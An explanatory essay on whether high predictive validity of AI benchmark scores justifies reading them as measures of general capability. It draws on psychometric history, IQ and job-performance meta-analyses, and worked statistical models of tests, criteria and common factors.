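# Construct Validity and Predictive Validity in AI Capability Evaluations

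## Tests, criteria and constructs: the terms of the question

Predictive validity and construct validity are terms from psychological testing. A test's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast a stated outcome outside the test, such as school grades. Its construct validity is how justified we are in interpreting the scores as a measure of the attribute the test's name suggests, such as intelligence or anxiety. Good predictive validity does not establish construct validity. IQ scores forecast school achievement well, for example, but psychologists still dispute whether they measure intelligence in any broad sense. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers and buyers judge AI systems largely by test scores and then describe the systems in general words like "capable" and "intelligent".

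On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5.2. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. The model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of programming work, the best result among the five models compared on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. A reader might conclude from this score that the model will do well at similar coding work, or that it is generally capable. Anthropic's slogan for the model encourages the second conclusion by beginning "Next generation of intelligence", though the rest of the slogan narrows the claim to knowledge work and coding.

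Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the previous version of FrontierCode, a test made by the software company Cognition. Each task gives the model a real open-source software project and one reported problem, which the model works on alone. Hidden tests and a checklist then determine whether the fix is good enough to merge, that is, to become part of the project. The project's maintainers, who normally decide what to merge, write the checklist. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* explains that in the original version, a solution passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would require before merging.

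One could test the coding claim by having several models work on projects from outside the benchmark and counting how many of their fixes the maintainers accept. If models with higher FrontierCode scores get more fixes accepted, the claim is well supported, and no theory of what goes on inside the models is needed. But accepted fixes would be little evidence for or against the claim about general capability. Testing that claim requires results on work unlike programming, preferably work that nobody had in mind when writing the benchmark. Anthropic's comparison contains a small piece of such evidence. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth of the five models on FrontierCode (at a medium effort setting) and fourth again on a second coding benchmark, yet it led on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with 53.9% to Fable 5.2's 51.4%. That result is some reason to doubt that a coding score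 ranks models by general capability, though it is no reason to doubt a forecast about coding.

### Tests and what they stand for

A test is a set of items with a rule for scoring the answers. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the simple example of an item that asks for the next number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer 21 counts as correct and any other answer as an error, and averaging over many such items gives a score. A benchmark is a test with a fixed set of tasks that people use to compare AI systems.

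A criterion is the outcome outside the test that someone wants to forecast. For a coding benchmark, it might be the share of a model's fixes that maintainers accept. A construct is an attribute that nobody observes directly but that should show in test performance. Reasoning is an example. One can watch a person or a model complete number sequences, but "reasoning" is supposed to cover much more than that. Freiesleben worries that people understand the word the same way when it describes an AI as when it describes a colleague. They expect a good reasoner to be able to handle a legal case too, and perhaps to have a good memory, but success on number sequences alone doesn't justify those expectations.

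### Correlation, shared variance and common factors

Most evidence about validity comes as correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1, the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. At 0, there is no straight-line relation, and below 0, high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other. The worked example here uses three benchmarks from Anthropic's comparison, which are the two coding benchmarks, FrontierCode and FrontierSWE, and OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer.

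| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 | OSWorld 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% | 81.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% | 83.5% |
| Average | 42.2% | 63.0% | 84.2% |

For each model, take its distance from the average on one test and its distance from the average on the other, and multiply the two. The product is positive when the model falls on the same side of both averages. Fable 5.1 is 9.8 points below average on FrontierCode and 6.7 below on FrontierSWE, so it adds a large positive product. GPT-6 Astra is slightly above average on FrontierCode and 4.7 points below on OSWorld, so for that pair it adds a negative one. The correlation, written r, is the sum of these products, scaled so that it cannot leave the range from −1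 to 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are a model's scores on the two benchmarks, and x̄ and ȳ are the average scores across the five models. FrontierCode correlates with FrontierSWE at about 0.90 and with OSWorld at about 0.52. These figures only illustrate how the correlation coefficient works. Five models, three of them from one company, are far too few to support conclusions about the benchmarks.

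Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two sets of scores have in common. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean. The two coding benchmarks, which correlate at 0.90, share roughly four-fifths of their variance, while FrontierCode and OSWorld, which correlate at 0.52, share only about a quarter. That gap is much wider than the correlations might suggest. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the classic statement of construct validity, applies the same arithmetic to a supposed test of creativity. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and the test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity.

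When one of the two columns is a test and the other a criterion, psychologists call the correlation a validity coefficient. If FrontierCode scores correlated at 0.7 with the share of fixes that maintainers accept, 0.7 would be the benchmark's validity coefficient for that criterion, and the scores and acceptance rates would share 49% of their variance. A benchmark has a separate validity coefficient for each criterion.

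A validity coefficient also does not reflect the level of the scores. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers reviewed 296 fixes written by models from mid-2024 to late 2025, mostly fixes that had passed the automated grader of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On average, the models' acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. If every model's acceptance rate had been exactly 24 points below its score, the correlation between the two would have been 1, but maintainers would have accepted only 36% of the fixes from a model that scored 60%.

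The 24 points already include a correction for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgements. METR also showed them human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68%. A criterion can therefore be an unreliable measure itself. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with a psychiatrist who rates patients for "compulsive rigidity" while a psychologist gives them four tests for it. By convention, the rating is the criterion and the tests are the predictors. But the psychiatrist samples behaviour much as the tests do, and may have based a rating on seeing the patient straighten a desk blotter. If all five measures correlate positively, Cronbach and Meehl would conclude only that they all assess some common factor.

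A common factor is a single unobserved variable that would explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. Suppose test A correlates 0.9 with such a factor and test B 0.8, and the tests have nothing else in common. Then A and B will correlate 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with each other. Factor analysis works backwards from the observed correlations among tests to the factor or factors that would produce them. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) found positive correlations between every pair of twelve AI benchmarks, with an average of 0.79.

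Factor analysis can identify a factor without establishing what it represents. Cronbach and Meehl imagine an investigator who builds an intelligence test from seven parts. Four of them (vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and finding similarities) correlate and yield one large factor, while reaction time and two tests of perception fall outside it. The investigator concludes that intelligence is "manipulation of words". Later evidence supports this interpretation, since people who score low have trouble expressing their ideas and misread complex directions. But performance on a block puzzle with mimed instructions then proves to depend heavily on the same factor. This result casts doubt on the verbal interpretation, although all the earlier correlations still hold.

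### Four kinds of validation

Between 1950 and 1954 a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Cronbach and Meehl worked on the question, and their paper sets out the four kinds of validation the committee distinguished.

Predictive validation is the simplest kind: one gives the test, later measures the criterion on the same people, and computes the correlation. Concurrent validation differs only in that the test and criterion are measured at about the same time. It suits cases where one measure might replace another, such as Cronbach and Meehl's example of a multiple-choice spelling test that would save the trouble of dictation. METR's comparison has this form, with the automated grader as the easier substitute for a maintainer's review.

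Content validation is the process of checking whether a test's items fairly sample a defined universe of tasks. Testers mostly do this by argument, defining the universe and sampling from it systematically. It matters most when they care about the tested behaviour for its own sake, as with a sample of the actual work. A benchmark of real software problems is arguably a work sample, but a set of hard open-source problems may represent other such problems well and still be a poor sample of programming in general, let alone of office work.

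Construct validation is necessary when no criterion or universe of tasks is accepted as fully adequate to define the quality being measured. Whether a software fix was merged can be observed directly, for example, but no outcome is equivalent to anxiety. The investigator then has only indirect evidence for deciding which constructs account for differences in test performance. Theorists disagree about what that evidence must include.

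Someone who uses a test only for prediction can ignore all this. Cronbach and Meehl observe that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. If so, it makes no difference to the employer whether the test measures dexterity, patience or spatial sense.

Their other illustration shows when predictive validity is not enough. Suppose that test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That coefficient, with a statement of the conditions and of how the students were chosen, describes the predictive validity of X completely. It makes no sense yet to ask whether the correlation has another interpretation, because nobody has interpreted it. The question makes sense once someone says that test X measures anxiety proneness.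 Perhaps X instead measures academic aspiration, and the students who sweat are those who badly want good grades. In that case, a threat to their money instead of their grades should give a different result.

Cronbach and Meehl then invent further evidence about test X. It correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, .55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and .68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients diagnosed with an anxiety state score higher on average than people without a diagnosis. The correlations of X with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which counts against the interpretation that X measures academic aspiration. This evidence bears only on what the score means. It doesn't change the original .50 correlation or make X any better at forecasting sweaty palms. Cronbach and Meehl therefore write that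 "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

AI researchers have since adopted this vocabulary. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, uses content, predictive and related kinds of validity to assess whether a benchmark measures what it is intended to. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sorts inferences from benchmark scores by how far they reach. Going from a score to expected performance on new tasks of the same kind is a generalization. It holds if the tasks are a random sample, numerous enough, and independent of the model, which rules out training on them. Going from a score to performance on other benchmarks is an extrapolation, and needs evidence that performance holds up on related problems and under other scoring methods. Going from a score to the ability that the benchmark is named for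 is a conceptualization. Statistics alone can't justify this step, which also needs an argument that the tasks, data and scoring rule cover what the name means. A claim about "similar coding work" requires a generalization and perhaps a short extrapolation, while a claim that a model is "generally capable" requires all three steps, including a conceptualization much wider than anything in a coding benchmark's name.

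### The question

Suppose a benchmark score has a high validity coefficient for one criterion, or for each of several. Does that justify interpreting the score as a measure of general capability, meaning competence across a broad range of tasks, including tasks nobody has tried yet?

Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions of very different outcomes than to predictions of similar ones, because each new kind of outcome is another chance for the interpretation to fail. By that standard, predicting ten coding criteria is weaker evidence than predicting three criteria drawn from coding, bookkeeping and laboratory work. Whether any number of criteria would be enough is a separate question.

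A buyer who only wants merged fixes, like the employer with the block test, doesn't have to ask what the test measures. But Cronbach and Meehl also describe a counselor who must predict how a client will behave in a situation for which nobody has computed the correlation with test X. The counselor has to reason from what psychologists know about anxiety, which helps only if X really measures anxiety. Someone about to give an AI system a kind of work it hasn't been tested on is in the same position.

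## What IQ scores predict and what they are doubted to measure

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is the total score from a set of short tests in areas such as vocabulary, arithmetic and abstract patterns. Publishers scale the total so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. For more than a century, psychologists have compared these scores with later outcomes.

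### School

Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children from age 11, when they took the Cognitive Abilities Test, to age 16, when they sat national examinations, the GCSEs. This is predictive validation in the strict sense, because the exams came after the test and their results could not have influenced its scores.

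The researchers estimated one common factor from the parts of the ability test and another from the exam results. The correlation between these two factors, rather than between raw scores, was 0.81. This method largely removes chance effects on a single paper, such as an unlucky question, so it gives a higher figure than correlating one test total with one set of grades. The two factors share about two-thirds of their variance (0.81 squared).

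The general factor from the ability test, which psychologists call g, accounted for 58.6% of the variance in mathematics results, 48% in English and 18.1% in art and design. These correspond to correlations of about 0.77, 0.69 and 0.43.

Pass rates show more clearly how well the forecast works for one child. Five or more GCSEs at grades A* to C was an important threshold at the time, and 58% of children with average g reached it, compared with 91% of those one standard deviation above average and 16% of those one standard deviation below. Few schools have another measure that separates 11-year-olds so well. Still, about one in six children at the lower level reached the threshold, and about one in eleven at the higher level didn't.

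IQ scores predict ordinary school grades less accurately. A 2015 meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues pooled 240 independent samples, totalling 105,185 people. *The Genetics of Intelligence* (2025), a review, reports that the average correlation was 0.44 when corrected only for sampling error. The estimated population correlation was 0.54, after also correcting for measurement error and for samples with too narrow a range of scores. These correlations correspond to 19% and 29% of shared variance, well below the two-thirds in the English study. One likely reason is that grades reflect a teacher's view of months of work, including effort and self-control. *The relative importance of intelligence and motivation as predictors of school achievement* (Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath, 2018) combined 74 studies that had measured both intelligence and motivation, and found that achievement correlated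 0.44 with intelligence and 0.27 with motivation.

IQ tests predict success at school best, partly because psychologists used school success to help choose the tests. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first successful intelligence scale in France in 1905, to identify children who could not keep up with ordinary teaching. They and their successors checked their scales against age, progress through school and teachers' opinions of which pupils were bright. A scale that ranked pupils in an order their teachers found absurd would not have lasted. This history does not make the forecast of GCSE results less accurate, but it does make the forecast weaker evidence that the tests measure intelligence in some wider sense, because developers had selected the tests to pass roughly that check.

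### Work, and the dispute over range restriction

The most familiar figure for job performance is a correlation of 0.51, from a summary of selection methods that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, trace it to Hunter's 1983 analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service had tried out in hundreds of workplaces. In jobs of medium complexity, the observed correlation between scores and supervisors' ratings averaged 0.28, and two corrections raised it to 0.51.

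The first correction, which few people dispute, allows for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and no test can predict the part of a rating that depends on who gave it. Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60, meaning that two supervisors' ratings would correlate at 0.60. The standard correction divides the observed coefficient by the square root of the reliability, which raises it from 0.28 to 0.36 (0.28 / √0.60).

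The second correction is for range restriction. An employer wants to know how well a test would sort applicants, but researchers can usually get performance ratings only for people who already have the job. Suppose a firm hires the top half of its applicants by test score. Among those hired, the standard deviation of the scores is only 0.60 of what it was among the applicants. The people with low scores, many of whom would have done badly, are not there for anyone to rate, and the correlation among the remaining workers comes out too low. If U is the standard deviation among applicants divided by that among employees (here 1/0.60, or 1.67), the standard correction for selection on the test itself is:

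corrected r = U·r / √[1 + (U² − 1)·r²]

Hunter estimated U at 1.5. Putting 1.5 and 0.36 into the formula gives 0.50, which agrees with the published 0.51 to within rounding.

Sackett and colleagues accept the formula and reject the 1.5. In most of these studies, researchers tested people who were already employees. In the others, the Employment Service tested applicants but kept the scores from the employer. So no firm in the data had hired on the test, and the range could have narrowed only indirectly, through some other hiring method that happened to correlate with it. The indirect effect is surprisingly small. Let r be the correlation between the hiring method and the test among applicants, and s the standard deviation of scores on the hiring method among those hired, as a fraction of the applicants' figure. The standard deviation of test scores then shrinks to:

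√[1 − r²(1 − s²)]

If a firm interviews its applicants and hires the best 30%, s is about 0.51. With a correlation of 0.5 between interview and test, the standard deviation of the test scores falls only to 0.90 of its value among all applicants, and U is 1.11. Hunter's U of 1.5 implies a fall to 0.67. Even if every firm had hired only the top tenth of its applicants, a fall that large would require a hiring method that correlated above 0.8 with the test. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues found between different kinds of selection method were around 0.5.

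Hunter had no data on applicants, so he arrived at 1.5 by pooling employees from many different jobs and using their spread of scores as a stand-in for the spread among applicants to each job. A pool that mixes clerks, machinists and engineers probably varies more than the people who apply to be machinists. A later set of 264 studies of the same test gave a U of only 1.06. Sackett and colleagues made no correction for range where they could not find a trustworthy one. They averaged the older studies, the newer ones and two European meta-analyses, and got an estimate of 0.31.

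The drop from 0.51 comes partly from the change in method and partly from including jobs at every level of complexity, since Hunter's figure was for the middle level. The mean observed correlation in the older studies was 0.25 across all jobs and 0.28 in the jobs Schmidt and Hunter used. More recent data lower the estimate again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and corrects for range restriction only in the studies that tested applicants.

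| Estimate | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | Corrected figure squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, from Hunter's 1983 analysis | 0.28 | 0.51 | 26% |
| Sackett and colleagues, four sets of studies | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.31 | 10% |
| *A Contemporary Look*, studies since 2000 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 5% |

Several psychologists reject the lower figures. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object mainly to the comparison with other hiring methods. If some coefficients are corrected for range and others are not, a ranking of methods may reflect the corrections more than the methods. Other critics defend Hunter's data. The test manual gives the spread of scores in each sample, and the samples were narrower than the workforce. Hiring could have narrowed them, but so could people leaving jobs they cannot do,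 employers promoting the best, and workers moving towards jobs that suit them. These critics also point out that studies of applicants and employees find similar correlations, which would be odd if only the applicant studies had lost much of their range.

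## How a test can predict success without measuring general capability

The correlation between cognitive tests and job performance, whether it is 0.22 or 0.51, measures how well the tests predict supervisors' ratings. Even a correlation of 0.80 would not show that the tests measure intelligence. A small model with invented numbers shows why most easily, because we know from the start what each test in it measures.

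### Two abilities, two tests

Suppose that AI systems differ in general capability, G, and in a narrow ability, S, such as skill at repairing software in one programming language. Repair skill surely depends in part on general capability, but S includes only the part that does not, so G and S are uncorrelated. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across systems.

Now take a benchmark T and a criterion Y, say the share of a system's fixes that maintainers accept:

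T = 0.4G + 0.8S + error

Y = 0.4G + 0.8S + error

The two errors are unrelated to each other and to G and S, and are sized so that T and Y each have a standard deviation of 1. The weights 0.4 and 0.8 are called loadings. The correlation between two such variables equals the product of their loadings on G plus the product of their loadings on S. T and Y therefore correlate at 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.80, which would be an excellent validity coefficient. But T correlates with G at only 0.40. General capability accounts for 16% of the variance in the benchmark's scores, repair skill for 64%, and error for the remaining 20%.

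A second, broader criterion, B, could be average success across many jobs that involve almost no software repair. B loads 0.8 on G and 0 on S. A purer test, P, loads 0.9 on G and 0 on S.

| | Correlation with G | Correlation with Y (narrow) | Correlation with B (broad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test T | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Test P | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

P is a much better measure of general capability than T, but a buyer who wants accepted fixes should still use T. Suppose one system is a standard deviation above average in G and average in S, and another is the reverse. Ignoring error, the first scores 0.4 on T and the second scores 0.8. The second system will also do better on accepted fixes, so T ranks the two correctly for this buyer. On the broad criterion, however, the first system scores 0.8 and the second scores 0.

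A high validity coefficient doesn't by itself show that a test measures general capability. A test measures general capability only if differences in its scores mainly reflect differences in general capability. The validity coefficient, however, depends on everything the test and the criterion have in common, which may include little or no general capability.

The first premise is arithmetic. The second claims only that something is possible, and the model is enough to establish it. The third is open to dispute, because T could be seen as a poor measure of general capability, just as a cheap thermometer is a poor measure of temperature. But a cheap thermometer's errors are usually random, so averaging many readings removes them. Averaging many versions of T raises its correlation with G only from 0.40 to 0.45 (0.4 / √0.8), while its correlation with S rises to 0.89, so the average mostly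 measures repair skill.

The validity coefficient also does not determine the loadings. If T and Y each loaded 0.8 on G and 0.4 on S, they would again correlate at 0.80, but T would be a fairly good measure of G. Someone who has only the benchmark scores and the acceptance rates therefore cannot rule out that a real benchmark resembles the original T, though the argument does not show that any does.

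### The limits that two correlations set on a third

Suppose we also knew how strongly the criterion depends on general capability. Would that be enough? If a test correlates with a criterion, and the criterion correlates with G, it is tempting to conclude that the test correlates with G. The two correlations do limit the third, but only to this range:

r(T,G) = r(T,Y)·r(Y,G) ± √[(1 − r(T,Y)²)(1 − r(Y,G)²)]

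The LessWrong essay *when is correlation transitive* gives a short proof. It splits T and G each into a part that moves with Y and a remainder that is uncorrelated with Y. The parts that move with Y contribute the product r(T,Y)·r(Y,G). The remainders can have any correlation from −1 to 1, so the most they can add or subtract is the square root. The range can't be narrowed, because for any two correlations there are variables that reach either end of it.

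Suppose a test has a validity coefficient of 0.8 and the criterion correlates 0.5 with general capability (G). The test's correlation with G could then be anywhere within √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.5²)), or about 0.52, of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, which gives a range of about −0.12 to 0.92. The test could therefore be an excellent measure of general capability, or more capable systems could tend to score slightly worse on it.

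The third correlation is guaranteed to be positive only when the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1. Here they add up to 0.89. Cases where the sign flips are not hard to find. *Paradoxes in Film Ratings* (Moore, 2006) reports one in a random sample of 100 films from a movie guide. More recent films tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.51), and longer films tended to have higher ratings (0.32), but the correlation between recency and rating was −0.15. This was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the whole sample, but among films of under 90 minutes, the newer ones clearly had lower ratings.

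Guaranteeing more than a positive correlation between the test and G requires a criterion that is itself strongly correlated with G. With a validity coefficient of 0.8, the test is certain to correlate at least 0.5 with G only if the criterion correlates at least 0.92 with G. A criterion that good could itself serve as the measure of general capability, so the main reason to use the test instead would be to save time.

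These are worst cases. The LessWrong essay also proves that if nothing else is known about the variables, and all arrangements consistent with the two correlations are equally likely, the third correlation will on average equal their product. For 0.8 and 0.5 that is 0.40, so a forecast of a criterion that depends on G is some evidence about G. But people don't choose benchmarks and criteria at random, and they usually know something about why the two sets of scores are correlated, which is more informative than the average.

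### Three ways for a forecast to succeed

The test and the criterion may call on the same narrow ability, as they do in the model. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) reports a possible example. The study gave 23 open language models from older families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, four well-known benchmarks of common sense and eight further tasks that should also need common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a speaker is hinting at. The benchmarks were best at predicting performance on two of the eight tasks. In False Beliefs, a model has to choose the answer that fits what a character believes, and in TRIP, it has to follow physical changes through a story.

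Gevers and Daelemans tentatively suggest that these two tasks are closest to the benchmarks in what a model has to do, which is to pick the alternative consistent with a described state of affairs. Models' rankings on WinoGrande, a benchmark that asks what an ambiguous word refers to, correlated at 0.88 with their rankings on False Beliefs. The correlation was 0.35 for WinoWhat, which paraphrases the same questions. A general grasp of everyday situations should survive a paraphrase, so the higher correlation may have depended partly on the original wording. But paraphrasing a benchmark of physical common sense made no reliable difference to its predictions, and with 23 models any single correlation is uncertain.

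A third variable can also raise both scores. For language models the obvious candidate is size, the number of parameters (the values adjusted in training). Suppose a test and a criterion each correlate 0.9 with the logarithm of size and have nothing else in common. The test's validity coefficient, its correlation with the criterion, is then 0.81 across models of all sizes but zero among models of the same size, so the test can't help a buyer choose between two models of equal size.

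Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar pattern in results from a public leaderboard. Researchers had borrowed factor analysis from psychologists, who use it on human test scores, and had interpreted the factors as capabilities. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. Psychologists don't have this problem because no single published number about a person predicts nearly every test score. For the newest commercial models, whose sizes are mostly unpublished, Zhu treats release date as the equivalent predictor.

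The correlations are equally compatible with two explanations. Larger models may be more capable in general, in which case a factor that tracks size also tracks general capability, or they may have many unrelated skills that each improve with size. Kearns uses a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities, plus measurement error, produce the scores. This model fitted the leaderboard data better than ordinary factor analysis did, and its forecasts for benchmarks left out of the fitting were more accurate than those of a rival method based on size trends. The scores therefore seem to reflect something besides size, though that is not yet evidence of a single general capability.

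The third variable need not be anything as respectable as size. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) describes a neat way to detect one in personality questionnaires. Some items are worded so that agreement indicates more of a trait ("I worry a lot"), and others so that agreement indicates less ("I am usually relaxed"). If answers reflect the trait, people who agree with the first kind should disagree with the second. If they reflect a habit of leaning towards one end of the answer scale, agreement with both kinds should rise together. Call the trait θ and the habit b, and assume that they are independent. Average answers are then θ + b on the first kind of item and −θ + b on the second, and their covariance is:

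variance of b − variance of θ

A negative correlation between the two kinds of item means that respondents differ more in the trait than in their answering habit, and a positive one means that they differ more in the habit. The correlation was negative for people and positive for language models. So if two questionnaires contained only items like "I worry a lot", a language model's score on one would predict its score on the other well, but more because of differences in answering habit than because of any difference in anxiety.

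The remaining route requires only that the test share material with the criterion, even if it measures no ability. *Convergent validity issues (1)* (2024), a post about questionnaires that psychotherapy clients fill in when they arrive at a clinic, gives an example. Among 259 clients, a short questionnaire, the CORE-10, correlated at .91 with a longer one, the CORE-OM. The post points out that the correlation should be high because the longer questionnaire contains every item of the shorter one.

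The same thing could happen with AI agents. Suppose a company tests several agents on 100 office tasks before buying one, and 50 of the tasks come from a public benchmark. Suppose also that success on any one task is unrelated to success on any other, so the agents have no general capability, or even a narrow ability that covers two tasks. If scores vary equally on every task and each agent gets the same result on a task both times, the benchmark score will still correlate at 0.71 (the square root of 50/100) with the company's result. Leaked answers have a similar effect when a model was trained on the benchmark's problems and the criterion reuses them.

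### Building a test to measure or to predict

Smits, van der Ark and Conijn show in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* (2018) that when test developers decide which items to keep, measurement and prediction favour different items.

A developer who wants to measure something usually looks for items that agree with one another. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, an estimate of reliability, which is how consistently a test would rank the same people if they took it again. A developer who wants to predict looks for a total that correlates highly with the criterion. Take n items with equal spread, each correlating c with every other item and v with the criterion. Then:

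alpha = n·c / [1 + (n − 1)·c]

validity coefficient = v·√n / √[1 + (n − 1)·c]

If each item's correlation with the criterion stays the same, alpha rises and the validity coefficient falls as the items correlate more strongly with each other. Five items that each correlate 0.3 with the criterion and 0.5 with each other have an alpha of 0.83 and a validity coefficient of 0.39. If they correlate only 0.1 with each other, alpha falls to 0.36 and the validity coefficient rises to 0.57. Weakly correlated items can each add information about the criterion that strongly correlated items would mostly repeat.

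Smits and colleagues tried both approaches on ten items from a depression questionnaire that 242 patients had answered. The criterion was whether a standard diagnostic interview had found depression. They built two five-item forms by removing one item at a time, keeping alpha as high as possible for one form and the correlation with the diagnosis as high as possible for the other. The two forms shared only one item.

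| Short form built for | Alpha | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | .80 | .33 |
| Prediction | .63 | .40 |

The form built for prediction kept the item with the weakest correlation with the diagnosis, apparently because it added information that the other items lacked. There are two reasons not to put much weight on the size of the difference. Smits and colleagues picked the ten items to make the contrast visible, and they evaluated the short forms on the same patients whose answers they had used to build them, which makes each form look better at what it was selected to do.

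A test with a low alpha can still predict well, even though a test's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. Smits and colleagues explain that alpha is only a lower bound for reliability, and a poor one when items have little in common. They show that a test with a true reliability of .8 can have an alpha of zero. People may answer ten unrelated questions very consistently, which makes the total score reliable, although it is hard to say what that score measures.

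Choosing items for measurement does not necessarily produce a measure of general capability. In a hypothetical pool of benchmark tasks, most have the loadings of T, 0.4 on G and 0.8 on S, and correlate at 0.80 with each other. One task has the loadings of P and correlates with the others at only 0.36. A developer who keeps the tasks that correlate most strongly with each other will discard the one good measure of G. In a talk, Smits (2018) compared test construction to cattle breeding, in which the offspring lose characteristics that nobody selected for.

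Psychologists disagree about how sharply measurement differs from prediction. *Providing a Context for Interpreting Predictions of Job Performance*, a paper from the testing organisation ETS, gives the usual view that a measurement's meaning depends on how faithfully it reflects a construct, while a prediction's meaning depends on its statistical relation to the criterion. Zitzmann, Krammer and colleagues (2026) argue in *The mythical distinction between measurement and prediction* that the distinction is unnecessary. In their view, measured and predicted scores both estimate the true score, which is the average a person would get over many repetitions of the test.

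*Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* describes an old method by the psychologist Truman Kelley that illustrates the idea. Suppose someone scores 130 on a test with a reliability of 0.8, in a group whose average is 100. One estimate of their true score is the measurement itself, 130. Another is a prediction that pulls 130 towards the group average, because a very high score is probably partly due to luck: 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 100 = 124.

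That is a reasonable way to unify two uses of a single test's scores. It doesn't remove the conflict over items, because Smits and colleagues were concerned with predicting a diagnosis made outside the test, not the questionnaire's true score. It also doesn't solve the problem of measuring general capability. The true score on T is 0.4G + 0.8S, so even if either method estimated it exactly, the estimate would correlate 0.45 with G.

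### Would many different criteria be enough?

A defender of benchmarks can accept that a test may predict a single outcome without measuring general capability, but could still argue that predicting ten quite different outcomes is another matter. Ten separate coincidences seem far-fetched, and general capability is the simpler explanation. Cronbach and Meehl reasoned similarly when they gave more weight to predictions of very different outcomes.

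The two-ability model shows when the objection works. Suppose first that every criterion has the loadings of Y, 0.4 on G and 0.8 on S, with its own independent error. Test T then correlates at 0.80 with each of them, whether there are ten or a thousand, and its correlation with G is still 0.40. Now suppose instead that every criterion loads 0.4 on G and 0.8 on a narrow ability of its own, unrelated to S and to the narrow abilities behind the other criteria. T's correlation with each criterion drops to 0.16, and P's stays at 0.36. Averaging the criteria makes the difference between the tests clearer:

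| Number of criteria averaged | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, when all criteria depend on S | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| P, when all criteria depend on S | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| T, when each depends on its own narrow ability | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| P, when each depends on its own narrow ability | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

In the bottom two rows, the narrow abilities average out across the criteria, leaving G. Each test's correlation with the average therefore approaches its correlation with G, which is 0.40 for T and 0.90 for P. The objection is correct for such criteria, and a high correlation with the average would be evidence that a test measures general capability. In the top two rows, adding criteria only makes the worse measure of G look better.

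So criteria are "unlike" only if they depend on unrelated narrow abilities, and a difference in subject matter doesn't guarantee that. Fixing software and keeping accounts are different trades, but an AI agent may do both by typing commands and reading long files, and skill at that would be a shared narrow ability. A third variable causes the same problem. If every criterion improves with model size, each for a different reason, their average will partly measure size.

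This is hard to detect from the scores alone. In the bottom rows of the table, the criteria correlate with each other at only 0.16, whereas Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve AI benchmarks. Correlations that high could mean that general capability matters much more in real benchmarks than in this model. They could also mean that the benchmarks share a narrow ability or a third variable.

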